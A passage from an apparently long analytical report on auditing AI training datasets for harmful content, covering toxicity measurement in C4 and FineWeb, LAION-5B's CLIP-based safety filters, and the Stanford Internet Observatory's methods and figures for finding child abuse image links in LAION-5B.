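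The presence of pages from Stormfront and Kiwi Farms in C4 is strong evidence that its filters let through text from sites that many developers would have excluded. Anyone with the list of C4's domains can check this without a classifier. All of the filters that Google's engineers described work on the text of a page. A short list of banned domains would have removed every page from both sites with almost no computation, but somebody at Google would have had to write it, and the C4 team was reluctant to write even a list of banned words.

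The amounts may be very small, however. Gizmodo gives Kiwi Farms' share as 0.00004% of tokens, which is about 62,000 tokens, or some 145 pages of average length. It is also unclear what those pages contain. They passed the blocklist, so they should not contain any of its words, but they could be anything from an abusive thread in polite vocabulary to a discussion of video games. A list of domains can also miss harmful text, because it will not reveal a hateful post on a large blogging platform. C4 contains about half a million personal blogs, and a ranking by domain can't separate the harmful ones from the rest unless each has its own recognisable address.

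RT and Breitbart supplied far more text than the extremist forums, but whether to exclude a partisan news site is a policy choice. A domain list can help a developer make that choice but doesn't measure harm.

### Searching a whole corpus

Auditors have to search the whole corpus to reliably find something as small as the Kiwi Farms material, because a random sample will often miss it. If C4 contains 145 Kiwi Farms pages, a random sample of a million pages would include none of them about two times in three.

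In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools for counting and searching text and applied them to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. The counting tool splits a corpus into pieces, processes them in parallel and adds up the results. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much as a book's index lists pages.

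One audit measured toxic language in C4 in two ways. Using a list of potentially offensive terms, it found that 0.01% of documents were toxic. It also ran a classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, on each sentence and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged. This method put the share at 5.75%.

Elazar and colleagues found 47 mentions of offensive terms unrelated to minorities in all of C4, compared with 3.55 million in OpenWebText, which is about a twentieth of the size. C4's figure is low mostly because Google had already used a blocklist to remove pages with common obscenities, so a search with a similar list finds almost nothing. Elazar and colleagues also found 158,000 mentions of potentially offensive terms for minorities in C4, which suggests a gap in the blocklist.

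Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier's higher figure may reflect subtler toxic language, and some of it probably does. But the one-sentence rule also makes false alarms accumulate, as C4's one-word rule did. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3 in every 1,000 harmless sentences, it would flag 5.8% of harmless 20-sentence pages, about the rate measured for C4. A very accurate classifier could therefore produce the 5.75% figure from a corpus with no toxic text. This doesn't show that the figure is wrong, since real pages vary in length and nobody measured the classifier's error rate on C4.

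The classifier should flag longer documents as toxic more often, and to some extent it does. It flagged 16.47% of OpenWebText, where the median document is nearly three times as long as in C4, and only 1.09% of the English image captions in LAION-5B, which are typically about ten tokens long. But it flagged only about 10% of academic papers, which are longer still, so length doesn't explain all of the difference. The word list flagged 17% of peS2o, a collection of academic papers, which was more than it flagged in any of the web corpora, presumably because many of these papers study sex, disease or discrimination and have to name their subject.

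Elazar and colleagues looked for personal information by searching for strings that resembled phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. They then read up to 100 matches of each type from each corpus to see how many were real. In C4, 92% of the phone number matches they read were real, so they reduced their count from 21.4 million to 19.7 million. In The Stack, a collection of computer code, only 9% were real, so they reduced the count from 505 million to 45 million. Most of the false matches there were presumably long numbers in code.

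The same check would work for toxic text, and it avoids having to know the specificity:

true prevalence = measured rate × precision / recall

Precision has to be measured on flagged items from the corpus itself, because it falls as harmful content becomes rarer. In the earlier example, an auditor who read a random sample of the flagged pages would find that about one in six was harmful. Multiplying 2.39% by that share and dividing by the 80% recall gives 0.5% again. Elazar and colleagues could correct only for false alarms because, they note, recall is hard to estimate. Their phone-number counts therefore leave out numbers in formats the search did not recognise.

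A count of document lengths in RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's first Llama model, turned up a group of documents that appeared to contain usernames or titles associated with pornography. Lengths normally form a smooth curve, and a spike at one value often means that a program generated many near-identical pages. The group contained about 90,000 documents, or nearly 0.01% of the dataset.

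*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) indexed for searching about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. SwissAI, a Swiss project to train a language model, had already filtered the text, and the indexing was part of the project's development. This made it closer to an internal check than to an independent audit, though the paper argues that outsiders could use the same tools. Indexing the German part took about eight hours on a supercomputer. Most searches then took a fraction of a second, but searches of the German text that allowed for misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds.

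Searches for terms from Weaponized Word, a dictionary of slurs and other abusive language, found matches in all four languages. The number of hits in the same text depended on the type of search. In the small Swiss German set, 53 terms averaged 15 hits each in searches for a single exact word and 21 in searches for the exact phrase. The average was 210 when a match on any word in a phrase was enough, and 520 when near-misspellings also counted.

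The totals for the larger languages are probably too low. The German set is about 5,600 times the size of the Swiss German one, but its any-word search averaged only 37 times as many hits. Every average in the four languages is below 10,000, which is where Elasticsearch, the search engine the researchers used, stops counting by default. If they kept that default, a word with a million hits would appear in their results as 10,000.

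Even an accurate total of search hits would include harmless pages. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" included a humour wiki, text from a translation dictionary and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. A search of an educational version of FineWeb for "vaccines cause autism" returned both pages that make the claim and pages that explain why it is false. The Post's journalists got 72,000 hits for "swastika" in C4, but the word appears in school history lessons and museum catalogues as well as on neo-Nazi sites. Auditors can use hits to find pages to check, but someone has to read the pages to judge whether they are harmful.

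### Where filters and readers disagree

Auditing a dataset by reading its text is also difficult, because people do not always agree with the filters, or with each other, about what should be removed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. Two were word lists, one a set of slurs from Hatebase and the other the Shutterstock list that C4 used. The other two were a toxicity classifier from the Dolma training corpus and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The study compared the filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content.

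Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept described a drag queen in a story as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

They also wanted to remove sentences that all four filters had passed. One was an advert for sexual webcam performers, which a student described as objectifying sex workers. Another advertised cannabis sweets. The filters probably passed both because neither contains hate speech or an obscenity.

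The researchers deliberately chose many hard cases, sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so it doesn't follow that 88.5% of what these filters remove from the web is harmless. The students also judged whether keeping a sentence would do more harm than losing it, not whether it was toxic. They agreed 85% of the time, but because they mostly chose to keep sentences, they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Their reasons also conflicted. One escort advert was judged worth keeping because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented, although it was not very different from the webcam advert.

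The guardrails provide more evidence of what the filters missed, but it is less reliable. Stranisci and colleagues ran them on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard mostly flagged possible breaches of copyright or privacy, which none of the four filters is meant to detect. The results from MD-Judge, a guardrail from an academic project, are more relevant because it put 2,948 of the sentences in a category that includes toxic language, which three of the filters do target. But the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged. If they had rejected MD-Judge's classifications of these sentences at the same rate, only about 260 of the 2,948 would count as sentences the filters should have caught.

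### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The figures from these studies don't show which corpus contains the most harmful text or whether the web is improving, because the studies used different tools. Luccioni and Viviano's tools flagged 4 to 6% of Common Crawl pages for hate speech in 2020 (Altemir Marinas and colleagues give this as 2 to 6%). Mendu and colleagues' prompt later labelled 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as toxic for hate and violence. This 20- to 30-fold gap does not reflect an equal fall in hateful content on the web. The older tools looked for hateful language, including where a page only quoted or discussed it, while the newer prompt included instructions to set such pages apart. Adding the topical pages in that category raises the newer figure only to 1.4%, so much of the gap must come from other differences between the tools.

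Researchers have put C4's toxic rate at 0.01%, 2.1% or 5.75%, depending on whether they used a word list, GPT-4o or a sentence classifier. None of these figures corrects for the detector's errors. The studies also count different units, and the toxic shares of pages, tokens and sentences can differ widely for the same text. In some studies, one toxic sentence makes a whole page count as toxic, though it barely changes the share of tokens.

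Comparisons within one study are safer because the same detector examined every corpus, but they can still mislead. Mendu and colleagues found almost twice as many toxic pages in FineWeb as in C4. They also found more topical pages in FineWeb, and their prompt tended to mislabel news reports. If it mislabeled one topical page in ten as toxic, the error would inflate FineWeb's toxic rate by about 1.1 percentage points and C4's by 0.7. FineWeb's corrected rate would probably still be higher, but by less than the table shows.

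The older percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Luccioni and Viviano measured web text from late 2020 with classifiers built for social media posts, and the Post's domain list describes a snapshot from April 2019. Both showed that harmful text was present when few people had checked. A developer who filters a new crawl in 2026 with a different method can't use either to estimate how much harmful text remains, and would have to sample the new dataset and read some of it.

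## How LAION-5B was filtered before release

LAION's safety filters deleted only a narrow class of sexual images and labelled the other images they flagged, whereas C4's filters deleted every page they caught. A prohibited image could therefore end up in LAION-5B because the filters missed it (a detection failure) or because they flagged it without deleting it (a handling failure). Fixing a detection failure takes a better detector, but a handling failure can be fixed just by changing the rule for flagged images.

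### Matching pictures with captions

LAION's programmers took image links and alt text from Common Crawl and sorted the captions by language. About 300 small cloud computers then downloaded the pictures, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, downloading the crawl's 50 billion images would take four to six months, which roughly matches the collection period of September 2021 to January 2022 that Schuhmann and colleagues report. LAION could most easily have compared the images with hash lists during this stage, while its computers held them.

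The programmers dropped captions of fewer than five characters and images smaller than 5 kilobytes. They then used CLIP to turn each picture into an embedding u and its caption into an embedding v, and calculated how well the two matched (their cosine similarity):

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine similarity between an image's embedding and its caption's embedding is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In practice, even an accurate caption may score only about 0.3. LAION removed English image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26.

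This step does not screen for safety, so an accurately captioned pornographic image passes as easily as any other image with an accurate caption.

CLIP filtering can even favour offensive captions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) showed this in *Multimodal datasets* for LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with 414 million English pairs and a stricter threshold of 0.3. They gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The one that correctly described a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while the one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. The filter would therefore have kept the sexist caption and dropped the accurate one. The researchers wrote these captions themselves, so the example shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

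### The safety filter of 2021

*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), the announcement of LAION-400M, listed ten filtering steps. When reports of CSAM in LAION-5B appeared two years later, LAION (2023) cited steps 6 to 9 as its measures against such material.

These steps also used CLIP, which can compare an image with a single word or a caption. LAION wrote a list of category words, some for ordinary kinds of image, such as "landscape", and some for sexual content. The filter found the two categories closest to each image and used them to tag it.

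| Two closest categories | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is sexual | UNLIKELY | Kept |
| One is sexual | UNSURE | Deleted if a further test suggested a child or an animal, otherwise kept |
| Both are sexual | NSFW ("not safe for work") | Deleted if a further test suggested a child or an animal, otherwise kept |

LAION checked for images of children in two ways. It searched the caption for words related to children or teenagers, and it compared the image with a second list of category words on the same subject. The announcement is loosely worded, but both tests seem to have applied only to images tagged NSFW or UNSURE, since LAION kept ordinary photographs of children.

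To delete an abuse image, the filter had to recognise it first as sexual and then as showing a child. Suppose 1,000 abuse images reach the filter, which tags 90% of them as sexual and recognises a child in 60% of those. It deletes 540 images and leaves 100 untagged. The other 360 stay in the dataset, tagged as possibly sexual. These 360 are handling failures, even though the tests for children missed them, because LAION could have removed them by deleting everything it had tagged. The design made such failures likely because it kept tagged images by default.

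Schuhmann also reports a check of the tags on 3,456 pairs from the finished dataset. The filter had correctly flagged 4 sexual images, missed 8, and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones, which gives a recall of 33% and a precision of 5%. With only 12 sexual images in the sample, the true recall could be from about 14% to 61%. Schuhmann doesn't say in the announcement whether UNSURE counted as a flag. If the sample is representative, LAION-400M contained about 1.4 million sexual images, nearly a million of them unflagged. Schuhmann concluded that the total rate, below 1%, was low enough "to make this not an issue".

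The announcement gives no figures for the deletions. It describes the filter as very conservative because many of the deleted images were found to be harmless on inspection. Deleting harmless images is evidence of low precision, and a filter with low precision can also have low recall, as the check of the tags suggests. Nobody at LAION reported searching for abuse images that the filter had missed, and such a search would have been legally difficult.

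### The p_unsafe score

For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues replaced the three tags with p_unsafe, a score from 0 to 1. They collected about 682,000 training images in two harmless and three sexual categories, mostly by searching LAION-400M for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of chosen keywords. Their first classifier caught 96.45% of the sexual images in a hand-checked test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the harmless ones. They then switched to a smaller network that takes CLIP embeddings as input, but their paper doesn't report either rate for it.

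*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites LAION's figure of 96.1% accuracy for the p_unsafe classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled images. Accuracy combines missed unsafe images with wrongly flagged safe ones, so it is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects rare content. For example, a classifier that flags nothing would be 97% accurate on a dataset in which 3% of the images are sexual.

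The first classifier's test results do not apply to web images either. Three-fifths of its test images were sexual, and all of them had been sorted into clear categories. The classifier used on LAION-5B flagged about 3% of the images, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones.

A further weakness is that LAION used CLIP at almost every stage. CLIP matched images with captions, helped choose the classifier's training examples, and supplied the embeddings from which the classifier calculated p_unsafe. If CLIP placed some kind of abuse image close to ordinary family photographs, the search for training examples would tend to miss it, and the classifier would probably give it a low score. A second classifier, Q16, which labelled violent and degrading content, also read CLIP embeddings. (LAION did use a larger version of CLIP for p_unsafe than for matching, which may have made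 some of their errors different.)

LAION left the 3% of images flagged by p_unsafe, about 175 million, in the dataset. It recommended a p_unsafe threshold of 0.5 for anyone who wanted to exclude the most explicit pictures.

The LAION-5B paper reports that LAION used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content, but it describes the method in only one sentence and does not give the number of images removed. LAION did not save the unfiltered data, so outsiders could not check what the filter had removed, the way they did for C4.

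### Why LAION kept the flagged images

Schuhmann and colleagues give several reasons for labelling offensive images instead of deleting them. Researchers who study harmful content or want to build better filters need examples. People from different cultures disagree about what is offensive, and different uses need different thresholds. Automated filters also miss some offensive images and flag some harmless ones, and labelling keeps the wrongly flagged images available to users.

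These are good reasons to keep lawful images, as shown by the harmless pages that C4's blocklist removed. Some of LAION's critics also wanted more labels. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and colleagues recommend publishing raw scores from several detectors, for text and images, so that users can choose their own thresholds.

None of these reasons applies to CSAM, and LAION agreed that illegal images should be removed. But it relied on its tests for children to identify which sexual images were illegal, so it treated any abuse image the tests missed like lawful pornography. LAION could have protected against this by deleting every flagged image, which would have removed about 3% of the dataset. Schuhmann had defended the 2021 filter's false alarms by arguing that there were vastly more images to collect, and the same argument would have supported deleting the flagged images.

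The labels also help only if developers use them to filter the data. LAION did so when it adapted an image generator called GLIDE, removing pairs with an NSFW label and captions containing some common slurs. But Thiel told Hendrix that the developers of the early Stable Diffusion models, the best-known image generators trained on LAION-5B, had included the images classified as unsafe. He also said that most of the CSAM his team found had unsafe scores above 90%. This suggests failures in how flagged images were handled, although the team had looked first at the images most likely to be unsafe.

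The paper gives conflicting advice about the tags. The main text warns against relying on them to create a truly safe subset, but an appendix says they remove almost all unsafe results and give confidence that a generator trained on the data won't produce unexpectedly unsafe images. The paper recommends the dataset only for academic research, yet LAION released it under a licence that permits commercial use. Birhane and colleagues had criticised the use of this licence for LAION-400M in 2021 and suggested a non-commercial one.

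Like its own users, LAION relied on data collected by another organization, Common Crawl. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Fortune that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter the data it took.

### Pornography in LAION-400M

The first outside warning came within weeks of LAION-400M's release. On September 12, 2021, Birhane and colleagues used LAION's online search page to look up everyday words, such as those for nationalities and family relationships. Many of the searches returned pornography, and some returned images of rape.

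The search engine itself could have caused this, since it also used CLIP and might have linked innocent words with sexual pictures. To check, the researchers downloaded the captions and web addresses of the entire dataset and selected every pair whose caption contained one of three words, two referring to ethnicity and one to a religious role. For the three words, 34%, 28% and 16% of the pairs also had one of seven words suggesting sexual content in the caption or address, about 25,200 pairs in total. LAION's filter had tagged 59% of those 25,200 pairs as UNLIKELY to be sexual and only 5% as NSFW.

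The researchers concluded that the tag was unreliable. These percentages overstate how unreliable it was, because one of the seven words is "hot", which can describe weather or food. A simple string search would also find "hot" inside "photo", a common word in image addresses. If the search matched parts of words, many of the 25,200 pairs may have been harmless and correctly tagged UNLIKELY. The images the researchers saw are stronger evidence that the tag was unreliable, as is LAION's own check, in which the filter missed 8 of 12 sexual images.

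Schuhmann and colleagues credit this audit with prompting the improved tagging in LAION-5B. The new tagging addressed a detection failure but did not change the rule for flagged images.

### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues later examined whether the captions became more hateful as the dataset grew. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion pairs. They drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. Using a language tool called pysentimiento, they scored each caption separately on whether it was hateful, aimed at a particular group or person, or aggressive. They counted the captions with any score above 0.5.

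By this measure, 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M were hateful, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, a difference of about five captions in every 10,000. *Into the LAION's Den* describes this in its abstract as an increase of nearly 12%, a cautious relative figure that compares the top of LAION-400M's confidence interval with the bottom of LAION-2B-en's. The central estimates give a relative increase of 15%. If the rate holds throughout LAION-2B-en, about 8 million of its captions would count as hateful.

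The audit did not measure how often the tool misclassified captions. If it wrongly flagged 3 harmless captions in 1,000, false alarms could account for the entire LAION-400M figure. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, lists some scored examples. One is a joke begging someone to tell a man to burn his trousers, which scored 0.517 for aggression and would count as hateful. Others are plainly violent and degrading.

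The comparison between the datasets is more reliable because the same tool scored both, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But this does not prove that dataset size caused the difference. LAION lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, and the researchers suggest that this change, or the use of lower-quality parts of Common Crawl, may have contributed.

The audit also tested whether filtering images by p_unsafe, which is calculated from the image alone, would remove hateful captions. The tool rated 6.25% of captions as probably hateful among images that scored 0.5 or more, compared with 0.24% among the rest. But so many more images scored below 0.5, LAION's recommended threshold, that filtering at that level would have left about two-thirds of the hateful captions in the dataset. Some extremely abusive captions, including threats of sexual violence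 against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures.

### Why the question of CSAM stayed open

Neither the caption audits nor the 2021 searches could establish whether any of the pictures was CSAM. The audits could show only what people had written beside the pictures, and the searches could show only that some pictures were pornographic. A caption is poor evidence of what an image shows. Birhane and colleagues found innocent photographs of schoolgirls with captions written to attract people looking for abuse material. An abuse image can also have a bland caption, or one that suggests ordinary pornography.

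Looking at the pictures would not have settled the matter either, since an untrained viewer often cannot judge the age of the person shown. The law was an even bigger obstacle. Thiel told Hendrix that it restricted searches for CSAM and required anyone who found it to report it. The evidence before Thiel's study was therefore anecdotal.

Birhane and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large web datasets capture images of sexual abuse. They asked what rate would be acceptable, pointing out that 0.1% of a billion images is a million. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders discussed the possibility of such images in public chats that year. When LAION announced LAION-400M, it acknowledged that Common Crawl might contain illegal images and gave this as the reason for the filter.

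### The dispute over the filter

Thiel criticised the choice of category words. He told Hendrix that some of them made sense and had undoubtedly removed some abuse images. He said others did not make sense, because people who post such images would not use them or because they named a legal concept rather than something visible. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, so it is unlikely to recognise a legal category that rarely appears in captions. This detection failure made the handling failures more likely, because an abuse image that the tests for children missed could still be tagged as sexual and kept.

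His larger criticism was that LAION had not consulted a child-safety organisation. He said LAION could have removed all known CSAM while collecting the images if it had had such help. Tech Policy Press also notes that LAION never checked the dataset against known lists of abuse material. Hash matching would have avoided the need to choose words, though even a perceptual hash can miss an altered copy of a known image.

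LAION defended its filters as "rigorous" in December 2023. In August 2024, after checking the dataset against hash lists, LAION conceded that the filters had missed some links and that the best current filters alone could not guarantee protection from CSAM.

Another defence is that LAION lacked the means to do better. A LAION member, replying to mattmdjaga in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, wrote that people would have to review each image to catch every example, and that LAION probably did not have access to all the hashes held by the main American child-protection clearing house. This defence is partly right. The PhotoDNA service that Thiel used accepts five queries per second by default, so checking all of LAION-5B would take about 37 years. Checking only the 3% of images that LAION had flagged would still take about 13 months, so LAION would have needed a higher limit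 or its own copy of a hash list. It obtained such lists from child-protection organisations in 2024, after it withdrew the dataset.

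## How Stanford researchers found child abuse images in LAION-5B

People had suspected since 2021 that LAION's datasets linked to CSAM, but nobody had published a count. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, produced one between September and December 2023. His team used several automated methods to find suspected images and left all viewing of them to an organisation that could legally do it.

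### A tip that led nowhere at first

The tip came from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, according to 404 Media. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, Champandard had found a LAION-5B entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation. Champandard also noticed that someone had reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. Seven months later, when it was too late to check the linked content, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway because of its caption.

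When Champandard raised the matter publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, answered that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none. Thiel's team also found nothing at first, since PhotoDNA matched none of the links in the sample they received. This could have been because the captions were misleading, the links were dead, or the pictures were abuse images that were not on any hash list.

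The team then changed how they chose links. They took samples that seemed most likely to contain CSAM, based on words in the captions and LAION's own classification, and refined the selection once some samples produced matches.

### Checking links without opening them

Most of the first scans covered links that LAION's classifier had given a high p_unsafe score. The researchers had to narrow the search in some such way because abuse images were too rare to find in useful numbers by checking links at random.

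Stanford already had access to PhotoDNA because it scans all the social media posts it collects for other research, partly to protect its staff. The team submitted a web address to Microsoft's service, which fetched the picture, compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and returned only the result. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), an overview of automated content analysis, PhotoDNA computes the fingerprint from a greyscale copy of the picture, shrunk to 400 by 400 pixels.

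Like any hash matching, this step finds only copies of images already on a list. It also can't check dead links, and about 30% of the addresses the team tried were dead. Neither dead links nor harmless images produce a match, so counting them together would make the dataset look cleaner than it was.

Large platforms use the same technology to find known abuse images. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of companies' transparency reports, found that nearly all the organisations it examined scan uploads with perceptual hashes. Yet the Stanford Internet Observatory traced some of the known images to mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel said this was because platforms usually check a picture only when someone uploads it. A picture posted before the platform began scanning, or before anyone added it to a hash list,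 can stay up for years.

If LAION had used hash matching while collecting the images, it would have caught only abuse images already known in 2021 and early 2022. Hash lists grow, so a dataset that passes a check one year may fail it two years later, even if the dataset hasn't changed.

### Confirmation in Canada

The team sent the addresses of matching pictures to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline for reporting such material and may legally view it. The centre checked for false alarms, which Thiel considered unlikely but inevitable at this scale. For the other pictures, it recorded the type of abuse or noted that it couldn't judge the person's age.

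Confirmation is therefore very strong evidence that a picture is CSAM, but an unconfirmed picture may still be CSAM. A link can stop working between the scan and the review, and a picture of a seventeen-year-old may be illegal even if nobody can tell the person's age by looking at it.

Confirmation also mattered because the team used confirmed images as starting points for a wider search. A false match, such as Thiel's example of a random photo of a toaster, would have misdirected that search.

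### Searching for similar images

The team could use a k-nearest-neighbour search to find the k images whose embeddings were closest to that of a confirmed abuse image. Thiel compared this to a reverse image search that matches images by theme instead of appearance.

The search doesn't need captions or access to the pictures, so it can find an abuse image that has a bland caption. 404 Media reports that related images of the same victims were clustered, which helped the search find more. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the dataset.

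| Stage in one segment | Number |
|---|---|
| First PhotoDNA matches, used as starting points | 27 |
| Similar images found | 2,773 |
| Similar images still online | 1,954 |
| New PhotoDNA matches among them | 88 |
| Different pictures among the new matches | 43 |

About 1 in 22 of the images still online matched. Even if LAION-5B contained a hundred times as many abuse images as outsiders eventually confirmed, someone checking links at random would have to check about 58,000 to find one.

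The search raised the number of matches in this segment from 27 to 115. The 88 new matches came from only 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times. The number of links therefore can't be used as the number of pictures, let alone the number of victims.

Another 819 of the similar images, or 30%, were no longer online. If abuse images were as common among these as among the rest, about 37 of the missing images would have been matches. The true number could be higher, because hosts and police have a particular reason to remove such images.

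Some of the 1,866 live images that didn't match may still have been abuse images, because PhotoDNA recognises only known material. The neighbour search finds candidates but can't confirm whether they show abuse. It also starts from images the team already had, so it tends to miss abuse images that don't resemble them.

### New images and exact copies

To look for unknown material, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. The classifier estimates the probability that an image is CSAM from its content, so it can flag images that aren't on any list of known material. The team ran it in a temporary cloud environment on images that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the URLs of the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.

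Thorn's classifier was the team's only tool designed to recognise abuse images that no organisation had catalogued. But it will make mistakes, especially about age. The Canadian centre reviewed only the classifier's top results, so it would have missed an abuse image with a middling score. Thiel's abstract mentions "many new candidates" that outside parties then verified, so the wider search found material beyond the first hash matches.

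The last method used exact fingerprints. LAION's metadata included a cryptographic hash for images, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for CSAM reports, gave the team access to hashes of known CSAM, so the team could compare the two lists. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, NCMEC holds two kinds of cryptographic hash, MD5 and SHA-1, as well as PhotoDNA fingerprints.

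Thiel called this "not the most desirable way to do it", because it finds only exact copies. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, so the method must have missed many copies. But unlike PhotoDNA here, it can still find a match after an image's link dies, because the hash describes the file as it was when the hash was computed. The comparison also takes so little computation that the team could run it on images with low unsafe scores, which it had few other ways to check.

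### The figures, and why some outlets printed 1,679

The team identified 3,226 suspected entries using a combination of methods, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Gizmodo incorrectly credited PhotoDNA with all 3,226.

The other 2,218 include entries that nobody was able to confirm as CSAM, which doesn't mean that someone examined and cleared them. It would be a mistake to treat the 2,218 as false alarms or to count them all as CSAM. The safest figure to quote is 1,008, as a minimum.

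David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, a story for The Verge, reported a third number, "at least 1,679 illegal images". Stanford's record for Thiel's report shows seven modifications after its publication on December 20, 2023: three on December 21, one each on December 22, 23 and 26, and one on April 23, 2024. Stanford may have corrected 1,679 to 1,008 in one of these.

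The dates don't fit, though. The Verge's story appeared on December 20, before the first recorded modification, and 404 Media was already citing 1,008 that morning. Both figures must have been available at about the same time.

More likely, reporters worked from different drafts. LAION received an embargoed copy the day before publication, and Stanford also shared the study with 404 Media in advance. The 404 Media article appears to include a figure from an earlier draft. It gives the 3,226 suspected entries at the top, but further down it refers to "at least 2,000" and describes those as confirmed by third parties. The Verge may have had a draft with another total, or may have used a subtotal. Stanford's record lists the dates of the changes but not their content, so this explanation remains an inference.

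### How many more there might be

The Stanford researchers called their count "inherently a significant undercount". They gave four reasons, quoted by 404 Media: hash lists are incomplete, pictures had disappeared, the team had no access to the original images LAION had processed, and classifiers of unsafe content are only moderately accurate. SiliconANGLE (2023) also noted that the team examined only a subset of the dataset.

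Thiel first told Hendrix that the true number was "at least probably 30% bigger", because 30% of the links were dead, then widened the estimate to 30 to 50%. His gut feeling was that the total could be two to five times what the team had found.

The lower estimate is slightly off. If 30% of the abuse images had disappeared, those found would be 70% of the total, so the total would be 43% larger than the number found (1/0.7 = 1.43). If abuse images disappear faster than other pictures, as Thiel expected, the undercount grows quickly. The total would be twice the number found if half had disappeared, and five times if four-fifths had.

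The other losses multiply with this one. Suppose half of the abuse images were in the part of the dataset that the team searched, 70% of those were still online, and 60% of those were on a hash list. The search would find

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21%

of the total, which would then be almost five times the number found. The neighbour search, Thorn's classifier and the exact hashes would recover some of the rest. None of these individual losses is extreme, so two to five times is a reasonable guess. It is still a guess, however, and Thiel didn't say whether he was multiplying the confirmed entries or the suspected ones. The range is about 2,000 to 5,000 in the first case and 6,500 to 16,000 in the second.

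### What the unsafe scores of the hits can't show

Thiel told Hendrix that most of the CSAM his team found had unsafe scores above 90%. The team had started with high-scoring images, so it would have found mostly high-scoring CSAM even if much of the rest had scored lower. The finding therefore doesn't show that deleting high-scoring images would remove most of the CSAM.

Let h be the share of all abuse images that have high scores. If the search finds a fraction a of the high-scoring ones and a fraction b of the others, the share of high scores among the finds is

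h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

The following table assumes that the search finds 50% of the high-scoring abuse images and 1% of the others.

| High-scoring share of all abuse images | High-scoring share of those found |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 10% | 85% |

In the last row, 90% of the abuse images have low scores, but 85% of those found have high scores. Someone who saw only the images found would think the classifier had worked well, but deleting every high-scoring image would remove only a tenth of the abuse images.

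The neighbour search only partly corrects this. It ignores the scores, and Thiel said it produced candidates that had not ranked at the top in the first scan. But LAION's classifier calculated p_unsafe from an image's embedding, so images with similar embeddings will usually have similar scores, and a search that starts from high-scoring images will mostly find other high-scoring images.

A good part of the abuse images probably scored high, because LAION trained the classifier to recognise sexual images and most CSAM is sexual. The hits are poor evidence of how large that part was, but that doesn't make it likely that 90% of the abuse images had low scores.

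The exact hash matches would be better evidence, because that comparison doesn't need to start from the unsafe scores. If most of those matches also scored above 90%, the classifier would look considerably more reliable, at least for known images, but Thiel's remark to Hendrix covered all the CSAM together.

A random sample of low-scoring links would be better still, and it might have been feasible. PhotoDNA's default limit of five queries a second allows about 18 million checks in six weeks. If 3,000 recognisable abuse images were still online among the 5.7 billion or so links that LAION's classifier had not flagged, a sample of that size would contain about ten on average. If it contained none, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 950 remained there. That estimate would cover only known images that were still online, but it would provide some information about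 the 97% of the dataset that the search had barely covered.

### "Only links" and a tiny fraction

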